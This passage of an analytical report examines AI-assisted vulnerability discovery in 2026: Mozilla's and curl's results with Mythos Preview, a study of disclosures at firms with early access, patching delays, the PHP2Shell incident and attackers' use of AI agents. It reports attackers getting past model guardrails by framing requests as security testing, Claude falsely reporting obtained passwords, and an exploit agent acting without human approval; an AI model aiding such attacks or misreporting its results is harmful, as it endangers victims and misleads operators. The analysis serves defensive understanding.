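Two software projects have published detailed accounts of what the model found in their own code, and the results could hardly be more different.

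Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with its usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the AI model with 271 of the fixes, all in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41 bugs. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview (fixed in other releases), another third with other AI models, and the rest with older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for roughly 310 of the 423 fixes.

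Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing, such as opening a web page, could trigger them. Mozilla bases this rating on the kind of crash a bug causes and generally doesn't build an exploit, so high severity doesn't necessarily mean that an attacker could have taken over a computer with any one of these bugs. Firefox also runs each website's code inside a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program away from other systems, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. The model found some ways out of the sandbox, which fuzzers rarely find.

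Mozilla also learned that one of its earlier defenses held against the model. In recent years, several researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with the shared templates from which Firefox builds its internal objects. Mozilla locked the templates instead of fixing each case separately. According to its logs, the model tried this route many times, and the lock stopped every attempt. The approach Majumdar and Chavan argue for, closing a whole family of flaws with one repair, seems to work in practice.

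Early access explains only part of Firefox's improvement. Monthly fixes had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) describes more than a dozen confirmed flaws from work with Anthropic's researchers, followed by dozens that Mozilla's experts helped to find. Mozilla then built a harness on top of its fuzzing system and used it with Claude Opus 4.6, which was publicly available. When Mythos Preview arrived, the engineers could swap it in.

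Anthropic points out that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla had also greatly improved its methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the model. Fixing the bugs also required people, more than 100 of whom contributed code to the effort.

The contrary case is curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the result on his blog in May, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* and *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Anthropic had offered him access to its Mythos model through the Linux Foundation, but this was delayed for weeks, and eventually someone else ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report.

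The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent several hours checking them and accepted one, with low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing."

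Other AI tools had already searched curl, leading to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, probably including fixes for a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledges that these tools had easier bugs to find. He also thinks that AI tools are far better than earlier code analyzers, and that any project that doesn't use them is leaving flaws for attackers to find. His result is therefore evidence that Mythos Preview added little to other AI tools on this program, not that AI is bad at finding flaws.

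Curl also had more than a few flaws left after the scan. Stenberg brought a release forward to 14 October because someone had reported a high-severity flaw, and the same release fixed 21 less serious ones (Stenberg, 2026). By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, another of his posts. In late May he had expected it to reach 30 by the middle of the year. Some of the later flaws may have entered the code after the scan, but curl is almost thirty years old, so new code probably doesn't explain most of them.

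One scan may be a poor test of the model. According to R&D World, Cloudflare's chief security officer, Grant Bourzikas, found that a single agent session properly covers only a fraction of a percent of a 100,000-line program. Cloudflare runs about fifty agents in parallel, each looking for one type of flaw in one part of the code, and uses a different model to try to disprove every finding. Mozilla built a similar system. A small project that depends on volunteers is more likely to get a single report from a stranger, as curl did.

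Curl's later experience also suggests caution about Anthropic's counts. In November a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed that 41, or 91 percent, were real problems, almost the same share of candidates that Anthropic's reviewers had found to be real in May. But they accepted only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and called the other 36 "just bugs." The two sets of findings aren't equivalent, because the reviewers in May were looking at flaws that the model had rated serious, and curl had recently raised its own standard. Still, even when nearly all the problems a model reports are real, most may not be vulnerabilities.

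### Thirteen firms with access

Two projects can't show whether early access helped defenders in general. In a November 2026 working paper, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London looks for an answer in public records. Mosk collected 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. All are CVEs except 720 that appear only in China's national database.

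Mosk uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in disclosures at firms with access to the change at firms without it. Comparing only the months before and after the launch would be misleading, because AI tools were improving everywhere and disclosures might have risen anyway. Suppose disclosures rise from 10 a month to 30 at firms with access, and from 10 to 15 at firms without it. The method then attributes a doubling to access, because firms with access would have been expected to reach only 15 without it. This assumes that disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate if nobody had received the model.

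Mosk's group with access has 13 firms, the twelve launch partners and IBM. His main comparison group has 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese majority ownership from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join at any point. For the twelve months from October 2025 to September 2026, he estimates:

log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + effect of the month + β × access + error

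N is the number of flaws published in a firm's products in a month. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β is 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.19, so disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms. The average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month before the launch, so this amounts to about 36 more a month.

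The increase stays between about 100 and 140 percent whichever firm Mosk leaves out, so no single company accounts for the result. He also reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect. Thirteen firms is a small sample for this kind of analysis, but a test that uses only the variation among those 13 would give a result this large by chance only about two times in a thousand.

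The choice of comparison group matters more. Two Chinese router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for over 40 percent of the Chinese flaws in those twelve months, and neither company is much like Microsoft or Apple. Mosk therefore also compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. Here the increase is only about 40 percent, and the estimate is much less certain. The increase is smaller partly because this comparison ends in May, when disclosures at the Glasswing firms had only begun to climb. Mosk had to stop there because some of the 26 may have received the model in the June expansion. Some may also have been among the unnamed organizations that had access from the start, which would make the gap look smaller than it was.

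Part of the 120 percent increase is probably due to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and which Chinese firms also could not use. When Mosk allows for a separate rise from February onward, the increase that begins with Mythos Preview shrinks to about 63 percent. This estimate may be too low, because the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. Separate rises are consistent with Mozilla's record, in which monthly fixes more than doubled in February, before the large jump in April.

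Disclosures of high-impact flaws, the ones that allow the most damage, rose by about 150 percent. The increase extended beyond memory errors to flaws that no automatic test can confirm, which benchmarks rarely cover. Disclosures of these flaws roughly doubled.

Mosk also checked whether the firms were just publishing old reports. Makers usually reserve a CVE number once they have confirmed a flaw and publish the entry when a fix is ready. At the Glasswing firms, the median time between these steps fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests the flaws were newly discovered. The shorter time doesn't prove that repairs became faster, because a firm that finds a flaw itself might reserve a number only once the fix is finished.

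The strongest evidence that the model helped defenders comes from the flaws that firms found in their own products. The average Glasswing firm published about 4 of these a month before it had access and 32 afterward. Outsiders' reports also rose, from 18 flaws a month per firm to 54. Some of these outsiders may have worked for another firm that had the model, but most could use only public AI tools, and reports from individuals with no known employer also tripled. So a good part of the rise in disclosures at Glasswing firms came from people without early access.

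Established outside researchers seem to have moved some of their work away from the Glasswing firms' code. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had been credited with a flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, relative to researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were as likely as before to report something in a given month. If they moved because the firms' own teams had become strong competitors, companies without the model benefited from it indirectly. The effect per person is small. Among the 981 researchers who had worked mostly on Glasswing firms' code, it comes to about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of the decline may have started in 2025.

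Faghani predicted from a model that faster discovery would overload the people who fix flaws. Mosk found no sign of this in the flaws he could measure. The Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to software makers, records when it reports each flaw and when the fix comes out. Its records rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent at the Glasswing firms. The groups that package Linux for users also fixed the Glasswing firms' flaws as fast as before, typically within a day of publication. Both measures cover only flaws already disclosed, so they would not reveal a growing backlog of unpublished ones.

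### Whether attackers lost anything

As Rescorla argued, finding more flaws protects users only if attackers would otherwise have exploited some of them. Mosk dated attacks using two catalogs of known exploited flaws, one kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and a larger one by the security company VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

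The percentage of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall because attacks become rarer or because firms disclose more flaws. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those, or 1.9 percent, within three months. In April and May the firms disclosed about 670 a month. If attackers still exploited 6.5 of them, the share would fall by about half, to just under 1 percent, without any attacks being prevented.

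Mosk finds no significant change in the number of exploited flaws when he compares the Glasswing firms with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, and he attributes the falling share of flaws exploited to dilution. In his summary of the paper, he is more optimistic and concludes that AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. The events did happen in that order, but this doesn't show that any attack was avoided.

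The fall in the share is less certain than the figure of "two thirds" suggests. Compared with the Chinese firms, it is statistically significant at one month but not at three. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, it is significant at three months but not at one. Attacks on Chinese products become known a median of 175 days after publication, while attacks on Glasswing firms' products are typically known by the day of publication. As a result, the Chinese group had only eight flaws known to have been exploited within three months, compared with 59 for the Glasswing firms. Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established.

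His case for a real gain is based on zero-days, which he defines as flaws whose first evidence of attack dates from the day of publication or earlier. The chance that a Glasswing firm's flaw was a zero-day fell by about 70 percent relative to the Chinese firms, and by about 60 percent relative to the large non-Chinese ones. The result held after he adjusted for the type and severity of the flaws. This is what one would expect if defenders were finding flaws before attackers did.

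But the way defenders find flaws can produce the same pattern. Many zero-days become public because someone detects an attack, whereas flaws found by scanning code are usually not under attack. As Mosk explains, adding hundreds of scanned flaws to the record therefore lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically. If the scans were depriving attackers of flaws, the number of zero-days should fall as well as the share, but he finds no significant change in the number. His best estimate is a drop of 29 percent, but the data are consistent with anything from a drop of nearly three quarters to a rise of more than four fifths.

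Mosk gives two reasons why a real decline might not be visible yet. First, attackers probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. Second, the 13 firms together have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect within half a year. Both are reasonable explanations for the missing evidence, but they don't show that a decline has occurred. A longer series should help, because a lasting drop in the number of zero-days would be much harder to attribute to dilution.

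The study provides more evidence on Rescorla's other concern, the harm from publishing flaws. Researchers and others wrote exploit code for the additional flaws about as often as for earlier ones, and a widely used forecasting system rated both groups about equally likely to be exploited. Yet attackers did not noticeably exploit more flaws in the three months after publication. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws from a longer list. If so, publishing twice as many flaws may do far less than twice the harm, at least until attackers can use similar models to work through the list. His figures rule out a doubling of attacks on the 13 firms, but not a moderate increase.

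All of these results concern software makers, not users. Mosk can see when a company publishes a fix but not when users install it. A hospital that is three weeks behind on its updates has not yet benefited from any fix that Microsoft or Google released in that time.

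## Do fixes arrive before attacks?

The sooner attackers act, the more a hospital risks by updating three weeks late. In 2025, the security company VulnCheck found the first evidence of attacks on 884 flaws. For 29 percent of them, the attacks began on or before the day the flaw became public. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites these figures, and also that only about 1 percent of the flaws published in 2025 had confirmed attacks by the end of the year. Most late fixes therefore do no harm, but nobody can be sure in advance which ones will.

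Finding a flaw protects no one until the flaw is confirmed and reported, the code is fixed, and users install the released fix. AI has made it much easier to find flaws and write up the evidence, but it has done far less to help the people who review and install fixes.

### From a finding to an installed fix

The search that turned up the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs of Mythos Preview, cost Anthropic less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, or at most $417 to $833 per finding.

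Checking the findings can cost as much as the search. In an earlier project, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox from Claude Opus 4.6, and Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities, about one in five. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that if an expert spends between half an hour and two hours on each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking costs between $255 and $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. The hours and wages are assumptions, and in open-source projects unpaid volunteers often do the checking.

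AI can do part of the checking. In the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), an engineer at the foundation, which funds work on the programming language PHP, describes generating "reproducers" that demonstrate each fault. The maintainers then decided whether it was a security issue, an ordinary bug or a mistake. That decision still requires an expert, whose time bad reports use up. PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities between July and October 2026, and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026).

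A confirmed flaw then has to stay secret until the fix is ready, which is awkward for open-source developers, who normally make every change in public. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns maintainers not to put a fix on any public branch of the code, because a change titled "fix SQL injection in login handler" reveals the flaw. A small group has to write and test the fix in private, without many of the people who would usually catch mistakes. The group also has to adapt the fix to every version it supports, and companies that build products on the code have to update them too.

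By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched only 75, and it had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The 530 is partly an estimate because some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic counted 175 of these as serious based on the model's own rating.

The number of patches is low partly because Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and much of that time was still left. Anthropic may also have missed patches released without an advisory. But several maintainers told the company they were badly short of time, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic says serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it would not yet include the hardest repairs.

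Companies that repaired their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic doesn't give their severity, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 75. Still, a company with its own engineers doesn't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report, which may also be why Mosk found no slowdown in repairs at the Glasswing firms.

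### The flaws that stay open

Verizon's yearly study of data breaches follows how organizations deal with flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack. Sistany cites the 2026 edition:

| Flaws known to be exploited | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Left entirely alone | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |

Security teams took no longer than before on the cases they closed. Qualys, a security company that contributed to the study, used a different measure and found that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days while the number of cases grew by 78 percent, from 296 million to 527 million. As Sistany points out, the median covers only closed cases, which were a smaller share of the total than before. Teams were therefore already falling behind when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and the new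 findings began to arrive.

In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) replaced its fixed deadlines for federal agencies with a system of priorities. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all of its danger criteria, but the least urgent flaws can wait until the affected system's next major upgrade, so some known flaws in government systems have no set deadline. Sistany thinks prioritizing flaws this way is the right use of a limited staff.

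A company that repairs 60 of 100 flaws has probably removed less than 60 percent of the danger because, as Sistany describes, companies tend to put off the most expensive repairs. For example, the PictureBox flaw lets any nurse open any patient's scans. If the program never had a proper system of permissions, fixing the flaw means changing every part that opens a record, and a mistake could lock doctors out. The company therefore has good reason to postpone the repair, even though the flaw is attractive to an attacker because it opens every record.

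The missing size check in PictureBox is a counterexample. It takes a line or two to repair, yet attackers pay high prices for memory errors in code that reads files from strangers. Sistany concedes that such cases exist, so he claims only that unrepaired flaws tend to be structural. This is a reasonable inference, but nobody has measured it, because software makers don't publish how many known flaws they ship with. Sistany wants buyers to start asking them for that number.

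Sistany also warns that a company's list of unrepaired flaws is worth stealing. The list saves an attacker from having to search the source code, because someone has already found, confirmed and rated the flaws. He says companies typically keep such lists in the same tracking system as their other work, with the same access rules. A list of Anthropic's 827 confirmed but unreported flaws would be particularly valuable to an attacker.

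Automated repair could shorten these lists. Sistany cites research systems that produce "plausible" patches for more than 80 percent of the flaws in tests on C and C++ programs. A patch is plausible if the input that triggered the flaw no longer does so and the program still passes its existing tests. He also cites a vendor's claim that developers accept 60 to 70 percent of its automatic fixes.

That can be true of a bad patch. Suppose the researcher's crash file for PictureBox gives the picture's size as zero. A patch that rejects every file with a size of zero would stop the crash and pass the tests, but a file with a size of one would still overflow the memory. Another patch might fix the overflow but reject every scan from an old X-ray machine that no test covers. So a plausible patch stops one known attack and passes the known tests, but it may not remove the cause or be safe to install.

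The tests also use flaws that have already been located and can be triggered on demand, which are the easiest to repair. Sistany argues that better patch-writing can't close the gap, because most of the cost comes from judging what a change might break, adapting it to older versions, scheduling the release and getting customers to upgrade. He knows of no cost breakdown that would confirm this, and accepts that he would be wrong if writing the patch turned out to be the main expense. Writing the patch was one of the main difficulties in the best-documented case of 2026.

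### Two years with a known problem

About 70 percent of websites whose programming language is known run on PHP. The security firm Quarkslab audited PHP's core in 2024. @IT reports that a developer working on the resulting repairs noticed that PHP could mishandle data when it ran out of memory. Nobody had found a way to exploit this flaw, so developers gave priority to clearer problems. Some of the proposed repairs could also break existing programs or let outsiders crash a site, and others required changes to extensions. The security team wanted agreement before changing such a central part of PHP, but couldn't get it.

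The foundation later admitted to a structural failure in its decision-making and resources, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reports that the foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP at the request of its foundation, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within two days Calif's researcher Ryan Austin had found several ways to attack the language, according to the firm's timeline in OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026). Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August, and OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. On 15 August PHP's developers confirmed that Calif's demonstration attack worked. Wiz, a security company owned by Google,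 found the flaw on 19 August with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A second, related flaw followed, and the pair became known as PHP2Shell. Either could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

Three groups had found the same flaw in less than three weeks, although it had been in PHP for more than a decade. This fits Chauvin's expectation that people who examine the same code with the same model will find many of the same flaws, though it is only one case and the groups weren't fully independent, since OpenAI ran the program that Calif was working under. Austin also said that he had used only models and tools available to anyone, so an attacker could have made the same search.

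The experts disagree about how much credit belongs to AI. Wiz's researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), say that without AI the attack would be "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, stresses that a person decided where to look and built on a similar bug from 2004. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) raises a version of Rescorla's objection, that flaws nobody could exploit without AI were effectively harmless. This argument is weaker because attackers have AI too.

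The repair took ten weeks from the first report, even though it was the team's top priority. OpenAI attributes the delay to the major changes that PHP's engine needed. AI tools helped validate reports and group those with the same cause, but the foundation says a person made every decision and worked on every patch. The patch was hard to write in this case, contrary to Sistany's general claim about costs, but he makes an exception for structural flaws and expects automated repair to be least useful for them.

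### From the first attempt to the first break-ins

PHP's developers planned to release the fix on 22 October. They gave it to Linux distributors in advance so that users could update at once, and OpenAI brought in security companies and government agencies. Sharing the flaws with more people made a leak more likely. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* combines the PHP Foundation's account of the final days with Fastly's web traffic records. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* adds an earlier event that Amazon recorded.

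| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread online, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP's developers announce the fix and bring it forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its demonstration attack |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after PHP2Shell |
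| 21 October, 07:41 | The software company Chainguard publishes products that contain the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's developers release the fix to everyone |

The attempt on 17 October came through an anonymizing network, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Someone with advance knowledge may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found them independently. The foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, has said nobody reported any exploitation before the fix. Both accounts can be true, because Amazon announced its finding only after the fix was out, and the attempt was on a decoy and so wasn't a break-in.

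A consultant who helped spread the CVE numbers on 20 October later apologized and said a contact had told them there was no embargo. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended his company's early release, saying he had consulted other researchers and had given the fix to everyone, not just customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The foundation objected that attackers could study the fix for six hours while most users had nothing to install. Chainguard's release didn't start the scanning, which had already begun by then.

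Attempted attacks increased quickly once the fix was public. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Very few seem to have worked. Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each withdrew an early report linking a break-in to the flaws, and no successful attack had been publicly reported as of the afternoon of 26 October, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

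PHP2Shell is hard to exploit because attackers have to adapt the exploit to each server's memory layout. Many servers also place code at random locations, one of the defenses that stopped most of the ExploitGym attacks. But these obstacles only delayed attackers. Later on 26 October, the security firm Dream Research reported that attackers had taken over 24 Palo Alto firewalls, two of them belonging to an organization affiliated with the US government. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* notes that most people don't think of a firewall as a PHP server, though the pages used to manage these firewalls run on PHP. Another firewall maker, Check Point, later traced attacks on its own products back to 30 October.

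The fix came after the first known attempts but before the first confirmed break-ins. Many organizations had also protected themselves by taking systems offline. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised them to consider doing this for any system they couldn't fix at once. London's Metropolitan Police and several Dutch government services took sites offline, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice. About three weeks after the release, ITPro reported millions of attempts and a handful of confirmed break-ins, though more may still come to light.

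On 19 November, PHP's developers fixed 18 more flaws, seven of them critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Exploiting them requires unusual settings or setups. Several, like one of the flaws fixed in October, occur because PHP uses memory it has already freed. This resembles the pattern Ozment described, in which one discovery leads researchers to look for similar flaws.

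### Devices that never get the fix

The internet-scanning company Censys counted 34.4 million vulnerable PHP installations two days after the October release, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. Cybernews' *PHP security Groundhog Day* (2026) reports that almost a month after the release, more than half of the 50 million servers originally exposed were still unpatched. These counts are rough because some servers hide their PHP version and others keep an old version number after receiving the fix. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 found that outside scans were misleading in both directions.

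Many of the remaining installations may never receive a fix. PHP's developers normally fix only version 8.2 and later. According to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), they made an exception for the October flaws and released minimal fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but only as source code that users have to build themselves. The flaws go back to version 5.4, released in 2012. According to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*, 7.7 percent of PHP sites still run PHP 5, and one estimate is that more than 800,000 machines run versions that will get no fix.

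The owner of an old website can move it to a newer version of PHP. But PHP also runs the control pages of many network appliances and embedded devices, as Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, explains in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. The owner of such a device usually can't replace the PHP inside it and has to wait for the manufacturer, which may have stopped issuing updates years ago.

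A device like this never gets a fix, so its delay in the PictureBox race is endless. Attackers learn about the flaw when it is published, but the owner has nothing to install and benefits only if the warning leads them to protect the device in some other way. Cloudflare set up filters against the known PHP attacks for all its customers, including those who pay nothing, but the filters don't protect a device whose traffic never passes through Cloudflare. PHP's developers also suggested changes to settings, but warned that these wouldn't make an installation safe. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, the European Union's computer emergency team recommended that owners consider disconnecting vulnerable systems from public networks until they could install and check the fix. A device that will never get a fix would have to stay disconnected permanently.

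## What have criminals and states gained?

To gain from a device that is never patched, an attacker must still find it, break in and take something of value. AI could enable people to carry out attacks they couldn't before, make skilled attackers faster, or let a single operator attack many more targets.

Each gain would affect the PictureBox hospital differently. If attackers are faster, the hospital has to install fixes sooner. Greater reach makes it a target even if it was once too small to be worth a skilled person's time. New ability means more attackers, however well the hospital defends itself. The attacks made public between November 2025 and November 2026 are mostly evidence of speed and reach. New ability is harder to demonstrate, because an investigator would have to know what the attacker could have done without AI.

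### A spying campaign and a zero-day

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes attacks that Anthropic detected that September and attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

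A state-backed group could presumably have hacked these organizations without Claude, so its main gain was being able to attack more targets. Claude was also unreliable. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic named no victims, so outsiders can't confirm its estimate of how much Claude did. In its March 2026 annual report, Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, did not regard AI as the direct cause of breaches in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

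The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a quarterly report from the company's threat intelligence group, describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with AI. Established criminals had worked together to plan a mass attack with it. The exploit used a flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. The flaw let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login step. Google told the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

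The flaw was a mistake in the program's logic and, like the missing permission check in PictureBox, caused no crash for a fuzzer to detect. Google's evidence that the criminals used AI is the style of their script, which had textbook formatting, explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the script. Google says with high confidence that AI helped with both. The criminals were experienced, so in either case they mainly gained speed.

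States also wanted to work faster. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them. Google thinks the group could not practically manage such a large collection of exploits without AI. Google does not connect this preparatory work to particular break-ins.

### One operator, hundreds of targets

Evidence that AI extends attackers' reach grew stronger during 2026. In the second quarter, Mandiant investigated an attacker who had taken over an organization's cloud computers and used them to run a team of AI agents. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours and stole thousands of other organizations' login credentials. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports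 that work on that scale is usually associated with larger groups.

In late August, attackers began exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a program offices use to manage printers. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a much larger campaign that followed four days after the flaws became public. The security company GreyNoise, cited by the broadcaster NDTV, found that the attacker had used hundreds of AI agents and compromised at least 395 organizations in 48 countries. Starting from an empty workspace, the attacker took just under four hours to make the first break-in, and later broke into at least 11 organizations within 26 seconds.

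Ordinary malicious programs could spread to thousands of machines within minutes long before language models existed, so the 26 seconds are less remarkable than they sound. AI probably made more difference to the four hours of preparation and to the work that followed each break-in. The attacker collected login credentials from 280 victims, which would once have taken a large team or much more time. PaperCut therefore mainly shows a gain in reach, though the attacker also worked quickly.

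On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free tool that uses a team of AI agents to carry out the stages of an attack. The developer "Autumn-27" had released it in July for authorized security testing. Attackers were using it by August, and some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The developer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a paid version still circulate. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* collects the main cases.

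| Attacker | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, which Microsoft describes as aligned with China | More than 2,250 customer environments reached through the software company ConnectWise | At least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike describes as a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organizations in 14 countries | At least 9 compromised |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
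| A South Korean gang (seven suspects arrested) | More than 90 organizations | About 8.2 million records stolen, mostly with ARTEX |

Some accounts of the ConnectWise attack greatly overstate the damage, which is better measured by the 162 confirmed cases that the security company Huntress counted. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the attack "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customers. The FBI's own statement, quoted in News' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), refers only to "attempted authentication", which means that the attackers tried to log in.

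According to the FBI, the kit lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks against several targets at once. That would give them an ability they lacked before, and the South Korean bank attacks are the most likely example. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, believes the suspect is a 26-year-old in China who used ARTEX and Claude Code. But a young person working alone may be highly skilled, and no public account describes what this one could do without the kit. The other three cases are clearer evidence of greater reach, since a few people or a single group attacked dozens to thousands of organizations.

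It is also unclear how many people use ARTEX for crime. Researchers found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet in early November, but some of these may belong to legitimate testers, and the count misses panels hidden behind firewalls. The FBI did not say how many organizations were breached, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*.

The ARTEX kit has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the user chooses, including Claude and GPT. Attackers' copies most often used cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the FBI's explanation that these models showed no observable guardrails when attackers presented their requests as security testing.

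Google regards the cost of good models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers, but some attackers steal access. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes break-ins in which attackers ran AI models at the victim's expense, running up $1 million in charges in the worst cases. Underground shops resell stolen access for as little as 10 cents per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process).

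### An attack that begins with a fix

On 16 November, three days after the FBI's alert, Google described a program it calls exploit_agent, which its investigators had found on a server left open to the internet. The program watches popular web applications for security fixes and compares the code before and after each one. It then uses several language models to look for the flaw that the fix repaired, write an exploit and run it, without needing a person's approval. Google said it was the first time it had seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop". Two months earlier, it had reported no fully autonomous attack systems in use against real targets.

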